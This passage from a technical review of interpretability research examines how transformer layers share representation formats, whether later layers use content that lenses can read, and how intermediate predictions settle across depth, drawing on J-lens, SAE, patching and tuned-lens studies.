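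The division into three blocks is also only approximate. Gurnee and colleagues write that the transition is more gradual in some models, sometimes with sub-blocks, and that sampling only 25 layers makes it look sharper than it is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the analysis on Qwen 3.6 27B for *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic had asked him to write. He found similar but less clean squares, with the workspace made up of two or three overlapping bands. The difference probably isn't due to his lens averaging over 25 prompts instead of 1,000, since tests in the original paper show that 10 prompts work almost as well.

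The early boundary is the least certain part, because all these measures depend on the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens may miss content in the first third of the model. The R-lens gives better early readouts, which suggests that some of the noise comes from the method. But their experiment with ambiguous inputs, which doesn't use the J-lens, finds a change at about 38% depth.

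### A small share of the stream, with many readers

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how much the J-space holds at once by rebuilding each state from more and more J-lens vectors, until another vector helped less than a random direction. The number of vectors reached this way is near zero in the first third of the model and levels off at a median of about 25 in the workspace band. With this many vectors, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance, after subtracting what random directions explain.

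Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were in the lens's top 25 anywhere in the band of layers, and only one or two were at any single layer. When all 80 words on the list belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared within the first few items, before Claude had read most of them, so a large group of vectors was representing a single category.

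The three blocks thus describe the format of a small part of the stream. Most features that Gurnee and colleagues found outside the J-space concern syntax and low-level bookkeeping, and these could follow a different pattern across layers.

Nanda argues that content inside the J-space should have a consistent format because many circuits can produce a concept such as "basketball" and many others can use it, so sharing one direction is efficient. A concept that only one circuit writes and only one other circuit reads does not need a shared direction. However, he argues for a consistent direction "per layer", so the direction could still change with depth.

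Gurnee and colleagues tested whether many components respond to J-lens vectors. They fed unit-length vectors into the next layer's MLP and compared the size of the output with that for random directions. J-lens vectors produce outputs no larger than random ones before the workspace band, but within it their outputs grow to roughly ten times as large. Outputs for the directions along which individual neurons write stay close to the random level throughout. These results support a format that many components read. However, the test used each layer's own J-lens vectors, so a format that rotated with depth could produce the same results if the next MLP were matched to the rotation.

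Their test of attention heads is more informative about direction. It checks whether the vector for a word, after passing through a head, still resembles that word's vector more than any other word's. A small group of heads transmits J-lens vectors both strongly and faithfully, and no group does this nearly as well for the other kinds of direction they tried. When these heads copy "France" to later positions, its vector keeps roughly the same direction. Switching off the top 1% of heads on these measures left 67% of the lens's top 25 words in place at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% for randomly chosen heads. The model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

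### Following features from layer to layer

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers follow content across layers even when it doesn't correspond to a single word. An SAE approximates a residual stream vector as a sum of a few features out of many thousands, each with its own direction. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer. They can then look for a feature's successor at the next layer by finding the feature with the most similar direction.

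Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared features across layers in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. In both models, more than 80% of the features at the first layer have no close match at the second. In GPT-2, later steps preserve 60–70% of features. In Gemma, about half of the features lack a match at the second step, and fewer than 5% lack one at later steps.

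The threshold for a "close match" is loose, since it requires a cosine similarity of only 0.3, or an angle of up to 73 degrees. Cho and colleagues also compared the 50 main directions of neighbouring layers' features as a group, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). After the first step, GPT-2 stays above 0.9, but Gemma scores only between 0.34 and 0.51. Although almost every later feature in Gemma has a recognisable successor, the main directions shift considerably at each step.

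Small changes in a feature's direction also add up across layers. If the direction had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its successor in the next layer, and each change was in a new direction, the similarity after ten layers would be $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found it difficult to match features directly between distant layers of Gemma 2 2B, so they linked matches between neighbouring layers into chains. The links seem to be real, because removing a feature's closest match from the model's activations switched the feature off much more often than removing one chosen at random from its five closest matches.

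A stricter test uses one SAE for all layers, so that a feature has to keep its direction to count as the same feature. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over many tokens, individual features were active at several layers, but for any one token they were often active at just one. Features spread over more layers in larger models. Correcting for the change of coordinates with a tuned lens did not clearly make features stay active over more layers, so a simple linear change of format probably doesn't fully explain why they switched off. The SAE's limit of 32 features per vector may also have contributed, because a feature still present in the stream would no longer be counted once 32 others were stronger.

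Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured rotation without an SAE. He used pairs of sentences in which one expresses a concept, such as formality, and the other does not. At each layer, he took the difference between the average states for the two kinds of sentence as the concept's direction. He then divided each model's layers into regions around the depths at which the two kinds are easiest to tell apart. Across 17 concepts in 29 models, the directions at the start and end of the main region had an average cosine similarity of 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimation error cannot explain this difference, since repeated estimates of the same direction have a cosine similarity of about 0.97.

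According to Henry, the direction then settles. But over the single step out of a region, where there was a next layer to compare, the average similarity was 0.83, still a turn of about 34 degrees. He did not measure whether the settled direction lasts to the output. It is also possible that no individual feature rotates. If the sentences differ mainly in wording at early layers and in tone at later ones, the average difference would turn even if the directions for wording and tone stayed fixed. Henry is a single independent researcher, and the second version of his work withdraws several claims from the first, so I would trust the broad pattern more than the exact angles.

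Two other methods train features to continue across layers. A crosscoder, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, learns one set of features for many layers but gives each feature a separate output direction at every layer, so a feature can persist while its direction rotates. Kaneko and colleagues trained each layer's features to predict those of the next layer, and found stronger correspondence between layers than with ordinary SAEs in all eight models they tested. Because the training rewards correspondence, this result shows that researchers can find features with clear successors, but not that features typically have them.

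### Within the band and across its edges

The claim that layers share one format is best supported for neighbouring layers in the middle of a model. Lenses transfer between these layers, most features in one layer have successors in the next, and words keep their arrangement relative to one another. Between middle layers that are further apart, this arrangement persists, but the directions that represent the words probably change. Comparing a word's J-lens vector at, say, 45% and 85% depth would test this directly.

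Zahedi and colleagues measured the cosine similarities between J-lens vectors and the fixed rows of the unembedding matrix in Gemma-3-4B-it. The averages at layers 8, 20 and 33 correspond to angles of about 87, 72 and 38 degrees. A vector's angle to a fixed direction cannot change by more than the vector itself turns, so a typical J-lens vector must turn by at least roughly 15 degrees between layers 8 and 20 and 34 degrees between layers 20 and 33. The real rotation could be much larger.

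At the late edge, the format changes into the one that the unembedding requires. Both the lens results and the sharp change in covariance at the final layer support this. The evidence about the early edge is less consistent. The big break in Cho and colleagues' features comes right after the first layer, which is also the only layer that Pythia 6.9B could not do without. Laptev and colleagues find boundaries after layers 5 and 15 of 26 (roughly 20% and 60% of the depth) and few new features after layer 18. None of these matches the 38% that Gurnee and colleagues report for Claude. The models and methods differ, so there may not be a single early edge.

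Researchers who edit residual stream states already allow for the format changing across layers. Nanda's group, for example, computed a separate steering vector for every layer.

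## Whether later layers use what can be read

A model makes causal use of some content if changing the content changes later computation in the way its meaning predicts. For example, if a researcher replaces the representation of "France" with that of "China" inside the model and it then names Beijing as the capital, the model is using that representation. A drop in accuracy is not enough to show causal use, because deleting almost any large part of the residual stream makes some answers wrong.

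### Swapping one concept for another

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports many tests of this kind. One prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8, and in its middle layers the J-lens finds "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model reaches 8 through "spider", Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant".

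They start with the J-lens vectors for the two words at a given layer, and make them the columns of a matrix $V$. The next step is to work out how much of each vector the state $h$ contains. The pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ gives the two coefficients, $c = V^\dagger h$, whose combination comes closest to $h$. They then exchange the coefficients (an operation written $\sigma$) and put the result back:

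$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

The edit leaves everything in $h$ at right angles to both vectors unchanged. It is applied at every token position, and the model then continues.

Suppose the stream has three coordinates, the "spider" vector is (1, 0, 0), the "ant" vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the state is (5, 0, 4). The state's coefficients are 5 for "spider" and 0 for "ant". Exchanging them gives (3, 4, 4). The third coordinate, which might encode that the question asks for a number, is still 4. Plain dot products with the original state would give 5 and 3 because the two vectors overlap, wrongly implying that the state contains some "ant".

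After the swap, the model's top answer is 6. A similar edit works on planned rhymes. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continues "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the planned word "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light". Since "morning" comes before the rhyme, the model must have used the planned word to choose it.

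They ran a systematic test on 50 two-hop prompts, which require the model to find an unspoken intermediate fact and then look up something about it. They swapped each intermediate for a random alternative from the same category, and counted a success only if the answer that fits the new intermediate became the top prediction. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

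A failed swap is weak evidence that the model ignores the content. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda argues that errors in the J-lens vectors probably matter more for editing than for reading, since an edit removes only part of a concept and also adds the error. Zahedi and colleagues compared J-lens swaps in Gemma-3-4B-it with pasting in the whole vector from a prompt about the other word. On country–capital prompts, the swap gave the new capital for 73% of pairs and the paste for 99%. On antonym and translation prompts, the swap almost never worked, while the paste succeeded 80–88% of the time, so the model was using those words even though the J-lens had the wrong directions for them.

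Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether different computations can use the same vector. They swapped the "France" vector for the "China" vector on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's answer each time. Across 16 such functions of countries, months, animals and number words, the swap made the correct new answer the model's top prediction in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Success depended on how strongly the original concept was present along its J-lens vector before the edit. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the J-lens vectors miss.

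### Does the intermediate contain the answer?

The spider result has a simpler possible explanation. If the J-lens vector for "ant" overlaps with the one for "6", the swap adds a little of the answer directly, and no later layer needs to look up how many legs an ant has.

Nanda considers a related possibility for the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might activate a general direction for Frenchness and, in parallel, one for capital cities. Their sum could favour "Paris" even if no layer used "France" to find it.

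On either account, swapping the intermediate should start to work at about the same depth as swapping the answer itself. Gurnee and colleagues tried both swaps over different ranges of layers. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model computes the answer from the intermediate. Nanda thinks this makes both accounts unlikely for Claude.

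His own replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, reported in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. Two-hop swaps at first seemed to have a weak effect, but swapping the answer worked better throughout. He attributes this to the set of questions that Qwen could answer. Swaps on multilingual prompts did replicate. The evidence for a genuine second step is therefore much stronger for the Claude models than for Qwen.

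Another experiment tests whether the J-space is the part of the representation that later layers use. For each intermediate, such as China, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's states over prompts that imply China in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. They split the resulting vector into a J-space component, typically 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. They ran the swap with each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts.

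| What they exchanged | Trials in which the new answer came top |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

Clamping holds the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from the unedited run, so later layers cannot turn the edited remainder into J-space content. This removes most of the remainder's effect, so the remainder seems to act mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

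The J-space has some advantage by construction, but only in making the model more likely to output "China" at some point. That does not guarantee the model will correctly answer a question about China's capital or currency.

### A calculation with two intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly answers with 49. The natural intermediate values are 21 and then 42. At the last token, the J-lens ranks 21 first from about 71% of the model's depth. 42 follows roughly 8 percentage points later, and 49 reaches the top only in the final layers.

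All three numbers rise together through the early part of the workspace band before they separate, so a fairly good rank for 49 at that depth doesn't mean the model has finished the calculation. The order in which the numbers reach first place is more informative, though the timing is coarse because 8 points spans only about two of the 25 sampled layers.

The order alone does not establish that the model uses 21 to compute 42. Gurnee and colleagues then used activation patching and found that each value affects the computation at the depths where the J-lens shows it. Nanda notes that the same bands of layers appear with vectors computed as simple differences between average activations. This makes it unlikely that the sequence is an artefact of the J-lens.

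### Readable in four tasks, used in two

The clearest case of readable content that the model does not use involves a Spanish passage that never names its language. Gurnee and colleagues followed the passage with different tasks and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
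| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

In the last task, the passage contained an inserted French sentence. The model still detected it after the edit replaced "Spanish" with "French". Across eight passages, the name of the language was about equally readable in all four tasks, but the edit changed nearly every answer in the first two tasks and had little effect in the other two.

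The model must have some representation of Spanish when it writes Spanish. It could get this from the unedited words of the passage or from content outside the J-space. So the result is specific to the "Spanish" that the J-lens reads at the question tokens, which the model needs to name an author but not to continue the text.

A second experiment shows the reverse case, in which the model uses information that the J-lens does not find. Language models can track the length of a line of text, which helps them predict line breaks. When Claude continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it wrapped them at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties had no effect on the line break. When Claude was asked how many characters the line had, numbers did appear, and the same edit changed its answer from 46 to 65. When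 it was asked for the first letter of the count, the edit changed its answer from "F" to "S". The results were similar across eleven passages.

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that do not depend on the J-space "automatic". To find more of them, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given text was almost unaffected. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the intermediate results it otherwise needed to hold in the J-space.

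### One word at two positions

A word that can be read at several tokens may also be useful to later layers at only some of them. Zahedi and colleagues tested this with prompts like "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The J-lens detects "Texas" at the "Dallas" token from layer 6 of 34, but at the last token only from layer 23, shortly before "Austin" appears there.

Swapping the state at the city token, with the new state at four times the original strength, produced the new state's capital for 92% of 40 pairs. For similar questions about world cities and their countries, the figure was 98%. Random edits of the same kind never worked. At the last token, the swap gave the new capital for at most 8% of the US pairs and 22% of the world pairs. In the Dallas example, the last-token swap made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento".

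Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city token and does not use the copy at the last token. There is reason for some caution, because in their other results J-lens directions generally have little effect on the last token's output until the top few layers. However, the edit in the Dallas example did change the output to a state, and the model did not go on to find that state's capital.

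Replacing the vector at the city token, "Dallas", with the vector for another city changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25. At the last token, the pattern was the opposite. By layer 25, the information needed for this answer had already reached the last token, and whatever remained at "Dallas" no longer affected the answer.

### A small transformer with a known formula

In a large language model, nobody knows in advance which intermediate results to expect. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, avoided this problem by training small ten-layer transformers on a task with an explicit formula. Each prompt gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and the model has to output the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$:

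$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the natural steps are to compute $16^1 = 16$, divide 255 by 16 to get 15.94, round down to 15, and take the remainder after dividing by 16, which is again 15. Three models trained from different random starting points averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases not seen in training.

$D$ comes last in the prompt, so its position can collect information about $N$ and $B$ through attention. Linear probes at that position recovered the intermediate value $B^D$ perfectly at the first layer. Two layers later, they recovered both the quotient $N/B^D$ and its rounded value with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 would be perfect). A linear regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotients. The final answer was easiest to decode late in the model,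 at the output positions. These results are consistent with the model working through the formula step by step.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions receive from the $D$ position. They ran a second prompt, the donor, and at every layer replaced the keys and values that the output positions get from $D$ with the donor's. If these keys and values carry the quotient, a donor with a different $N$ should change the answer. In the example above, a donor with $N = 100$ has a quotient of 6.25, so the answer should change from 15 to 6.

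Donors that differed only in $N$ or only in $B$ never changed the answer. When donors differed only in $D$, the models gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions therefore received information from $D$ about which digit to report, and this information did not depend on the quotient.

Two further tests are consistent with this. Blocking the output positions from attending to $D$ in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but extending the block down to layer 1 reduced it to 35%. The information that matters therefore reaches the output positions early, and some of the layers where the quotient is easy to decode contribute almost nothing. A search for a small set of sufficient attention links found mostly separate routes from $N$, $B$ and $D$ to the output positions. With about a fifth of the candidate links, the models still answered 93.4% of questions correctly.

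Training accounts for only part of the information about a quotient that a model represents but doesn't send anywhere. The probes could recover much of the intermediate information from networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. A random network mixes its inputs in many non-linear ways, and a linear probe can probably combine some of these mixtures into a good estimate of the quotient. Darade and Thorat also suggest that, because every position passes through the same MLPs, processing that is useful at the output positions may produce related quantities at other positions as a by-product.

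The result rules out the claim that the quotient found at $D$ is the one behind the answer. The models might still compute the formula, because the output positions receive $N$, $B$ and $D$ and might calculate a quotient of their own. The study does not work out how they combine these inputs. The result also comes from linear probes, which pick up anything that correlates with the target. The J-lens measures effects, so it should be less prone to this error, but the Spanish passages show that the error can still occur.

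### Facts that arrive too late

A fact may also go unused because it becomes available only after the layers that could have used it. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed this explanation in *Hopping Too Late* for failures on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon, then his spouse, Yoko Ono. If it identifies Lennon only in its upper layers, the remaining layers may not store whom he married.

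One experiment used cases in which a model answered two questions correctly on their own but failed the question that combined them. The method, called back-patching, records the state at one position after a later layer, reruns the prompt, and inserts the recorded state at the same position in an earlier layer. The layers in between can then process it again. For 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer.

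This way of counting is generous, because a 32-layer model offers 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and success with any one pair is enough. Biran and colleagues therefore present back-patching as a method of analysis and say that it is not yet a practical way to answer questions. The timing evidence is also mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, intermediate answers such as "John Lennon" became decodable at layer 8.9 on average in successful cases and 11.9 in failures, but in two of the six models they appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

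In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on four-hop questions, which require chaining four facts. They found that the final answer was decodable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer was decodable at the subject's token (layer 5.6). They did not see this reversed order on two-hop questions. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention layers select among them.

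Both studies decode with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a state into a different prompt and uses the model's output as a description of that state. Decoding therefore runs a large part of the model, which may complete a step that the original run had not reached. This makes the exact layers uncertain, especially for the very early answers on four-hop questions.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested the deadline more directly. Each prompt contained a question about a country that was described but not named, as in "the country of citizenship of" some person. At the last token of the description, Shi replaced the state with the model's own representation of the correct country, taken from the neutral sentence "This is about" followed by the country's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the replacement helped at layers 2 to 10 but failed at late layers. Across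 that model and Qwen3-8B, early replacement raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, not far below the 22–34% reached when the question named the country.

The same experiment helps explain a failure of fine-tuning. After training on a new fact, such as that someone is now a citizen of Japan, models repeated the fact correctly 97–100% of the time. But they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that required a further step, such as naming the head of state of that person's country. A common mistake was to give the intermediate answer, "Japan". Shi found that training had not moved the state at the description any closer to the model's usual representation of Japan.

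Replacing that one state in the early-to-middle layers raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%, with no further training. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. So the later layers could still carry out the second step, as long as they received the country early enough and in a form they could use.

Some architectures can also let a model use results that would otherwise be computed too late for the layers that need them. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) cites work by Yu and colleagues in which letting lower layers attend to higher ones improved multi-hop answers. Looped transformers run the same layers again, so the earlier layers can process a result that first appeared in a later one.

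## How often intermediate predictions change

To claim that a fact arrives too late, researchers have to identify the layer where it arrives, and they usually choose the first layer at which a decoder can recover it. But the decoded prediction can change from the right word to another and back again, so the answer may first appear well before the layer where the prediction last changes.

### Four measures on one trajectory

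Suppose a six-layer model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and its top readouts at layers 1 through 6 are "the", "the", "France", "Paris", "Lyon" and "Paris".

- First arrival is the first layer whose top readout matches the final prediction. Here it is layer 4.
- The flip rate at a layer is the share of prompts whose top readout there differs from the final prediction. With a single prompt it can only be 0% or 100%. It is 0% at layers 4 and 6, and 100% at the other four.
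- The number of switches counts changes between one layer and the next. There are four.
- Settling depth is the earliest layer from which the top readout stays the same to the end. It is layer 6, because of "Lyon" at layer 5.

A second invented prompt, with "the" at four layers and then "Paris" at two, makes the disagreement clearer.

| | the, the, France, Paris, Lyon, Paris | the, the, the, the, Paris, Paris |
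|---|---|---|
| First arrival | layer 4 | layer 5 |
| Layers 1–5 that differ from the final prediction | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Switches | 4 | 1 |
| Settling depth | layer 6 | layer 5 |

The first prompt reaches "Paris" sooner but settles later. Across the two prompts, the flip rate is 50% at both layer 4 and layer 5, so a plot of it would be flat there, even though both top readouts changed between those layers. None of the four measures accounts for the margin, so a switch between two words with almost equal scores counts as much as the collapse of a confident prediction.

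### Saturation events

In 2022, Geva and colleagues used the term "saturation event" for the point at which the top readout reaches the final prediction and keeps it through all remaining layers. The layer at which this happens is the settling depth. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, extended the idea to lower ranks. They applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news text and found that the ranks tend to settle in order. In their illustration, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44 of 48, "ball" in second place at layer 45, and "ribbon" in third place at layer 46. (Their statistics leave out late cases like this one, because they only count tokens whose top readout settles by 85% of the model's depth.)

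One proposal is that the model works on one rank of its predicted tokens at a time and moves to the next when that rank is settled. A simple classifier could tell from a state how many ranks had settled, with 91% accuracy compared with 20% by chance. Taking a state from one token's run after a rank had settled and inserting it into another token's run could also cause the rank to settle there.

However, the same order appears in a GPT2-XL with random weights, so chance may explain much of it. When tens of thousands of tokens have roughly bell-shaped scores, the gap between first and second place is on average about twice the gap between second and third, and three times the gap between third and fourth. Later writes of a given size are therefore least likely to change which token ranks first. This makes settling in order weak evidence that the layers compute one rank after another.

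*Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) offers a theorem to explain saturation. Under the theorem, a correct prediction at one layer stays correct in all later layers because the probability of the correct answer keeps rising. Real models do not always behave like this. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 Small on about 205,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Balogh calls the first layer that ranks the correct next token first the "first lock-in". Such a layer existed for 47% of positions, but the final prediction was correct for only 39%, so the model reached the correct prediction and later lost it in the other 8%.

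### Common words in the early layers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) measured flip rates in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points, had each model predict the next token, and recorded the tuned lens's top prediction at every layer. They also sorted each model's vocabulary into four buckets by frequency in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text, the next 90 and the 900 after those each make up somewhat less than a fifth, and the rest make up 35–40%.

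At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top readouts are among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of these common-token readouts change to a different token by the last layer, as do nearly all of the few first-layer readouts in the bucket of rarest tokens. If nearly all the other readouts outside the ten most common tokens also change, then about 85% of all first-layer readouts differ from the final prediction.

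Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". In early layers, attention has added little context and few stored facts have been retrieved, so the best guess is a very common word. Deeper layers then refine these guesses into words that fit the context.

They also conclude that predictions become more permanent with depth, because flip rates fall from layer to layer. The flip rate has to fall to zero by the last layer, where the readout is the final prediction, so the informative part is how quickly it falls.

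In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, the final prediction first ranks top at about layer 5 on average when it is a determiner such as "the", but not until nearly layer 20 when it is a noun, verb or adjective. For correct three-token answers such as "New York City", Pythia's final prediction first ranks top at about layer 27 of 32 on average for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. Gupta and colleagues infer that models use more of their depth for harder predictions.

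### Whose guess is it?

The tuned lens may be producing the common words by itself, because its training rewards it for matching the model's final distribution. Write $p_x$ for the final distribution on prompt $x$, and $\bar p$ for the average of these distributions over all prompts. Now suppose that the state at some layer carries no information about the prompt. The lens then has to return the same distribution $q$ every time, and its training loss, the average KL divergence, is

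$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, \bar p)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q).$$

The first term does not depend on the lens. The second term has its minimum of zero when $q = \bar p$, so the best possible lens for an empty state returns the model's average output.

For 100 prompts, a model's final prediction might be a different content word each time, with 60% probability, while "the" gets 10%. Averaged over the prompts, "the" still gets 10%, but each content word gets only 0.6%. The lens would return "the" for all 100 prompts. Since "the" is never the model's final prediction, the flip rate would be 100%, even though no layer had predicted anything.

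Real early states at least identify the current token. By the same argument, a lens that can recover only the current token should return roughly the average output after that token. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) applied a tuned lens to the input embeddings, before any layer had run. The lens's surprisals (negative log probabilities) had a correlation above 0.90 with those of a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. The paper concludes that the logit lens is too weak to find many intermediate predictions, and that the tuned lens may find ones that do not exist.

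The objection also affects the results on first arrival. A lens that returns "the" by default will match the final prediction in early layers whenever that prediction is "the". Determiners would then seem to need few layers even if the model computed them as late as nouns. Gupta and colleagues got similar results when they used the last layer at which the token enters the top ranks instead of the first. But this does little to answer the objection, because a default that never changes also settles early by this measure.

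### Three defences of the lens

Gupta and colleagues consider whether the tuned lens is biased towards common words, and give three reasons to think it is not.

They first compared each token's average probability under the lens with its average probability in the model's final output. The two match, so the lens does not give common words too much probability overall. But a lens that always returned $\bar p$, the model's average output distribution, would also match exactly. The bias in the example can occur without excess probability because it comes from taking the top word of an average.

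They also point out that every layer's lens is trained on the same objective, so an artefact of that objective should appear at every layer, whereas common words dominate only in the early layers. This would be a good reply to the claim that the lens favours common words regardless of its input, but the average-output objection predicts the effect only where the state contains little information about the final prediction, which is mainly in the early layers.

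As a third defence, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top readout in the early layers. The implication depends on how they made the cut. If they shrank the term for "the" inside every KL divergence, a well-fitted lens would give "the" about a thousandth of its usual weight and almost never rank it first, even where the model gave it a high probability. Since "the" remained common, they more likely skipped most of the training positions where "the" was the target. "The" would then keep its weight of about 10% at all the other positions, so it can still rank first on average.

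These tests don't resolve the objection. The 80% flip rate shows that applying a linear map to the first layer's state usually doesn't give the final prediction. It is still unclear whether the model itself guesses a common word and later discards it. *Bigram Subnetworks* provides some evidence that it does, since it finds that the first layer already moves states towards the format of next-token predictions. The flip rate of a lens fitted to the bare embeddings would be a useful baseline. Researchers could also remove the supposed guess from an early state and check whether later layers respond.

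### Switching between options

Gupta and colleagues also tracked the options in tasks with a fixed set of answers, including MMLU (a multiple-choice exam with options A to D) and SST (labelling a sentence "positive" or "negative"). The valid options rise to the top ranks of the readout in the first half of the model, then compete for the top rank in the second half. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B "constantly switches its top prediction", somewhat favouring A in the middle layers. On SST, "positive" leads on average until the last layer.

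These curves show mean ranks over many questions, so they do not show how often the prediction switches on any one question. The early leads of A and "positive" could again be defaults of the lens, since both tokens are common in ordinary text.

Gupta and colleagues also ran a patching experiment, which doesn't use the lens. They took the state at the answer position from an SST prompt and inserted it at the same layer of an MMLU run. Pythia still answered with A, B, C or D when the insertion was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was at a late one. The switch occurred close to the layer where the lens first showed only valid options in the top ranks. The same was true of GPT2-XL and Llama 2, but not of Llama 3, whose readouts included invalid options such as "neutral" around the transition.

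The early result means that the remaining layers can still get the task from the rest of the prompt. In the late result, the inserted state might contain only the set of valid options, before the model has chosen one, or it might already contain the SST answer. Gupta and colleagues counted an output as an SST option whether or not it was the right label for the source sentence, so the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

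### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, turned settling into a measure of what they call thinking effort. For each generated token $t$, they compare the logit lens's distribution at layer $\ell$ with the final one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In bits, this runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The settling depth is

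$$c_t = \min\Big\{\ell : \min_{j\le \ell} \mathrm{JSD}(p_{t,L},\, p_{t,j}) \le g\Big\}, \qquad g = 0.5.$$

A deep-thinking token is one that settles in roughly the last 15% of the layers (layers 31 to 36 in a 36-layer model). The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response.

The inner minimum makes the test for settling less strict, although Chen and colleagues describe it as enforcing "a strict notion of settling". A token counts as settled once any layer comes within the threshold, however far later layers move away again. The test therefore measures first arrival, using whole distributions. The threshold is also lenient. If the final distribution puts all its probability on "Paris", a layer with 30% on "Paris" and 70% on "Lyon" has a divergence of 0.49 and passes.

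They tested eight variants of open reasoning models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families on three sets of competition maths problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. In each of the 32 combinations, they sorted the responses into five bins by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with the bins' average accuracy. The mean correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best measure of the model's confidence and −0.59 for response length. The correlation for the deep-thinking ratio was negative in only two combinations. Correlations across five bin averages tend to be high, though, because averaging removes most of the variation between individual responses.

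Chen and colleagues ran a more convincing, practical test. They sampled 48 responses to each question, kept the half with the highest ratios over their first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. This was at least as accurate as a vote over all 48 and used about half the compute. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort, accuracy on the 2025 AIME maths contest rose from 92.7% to 94.7%, or about half a question on a 30-question exam.

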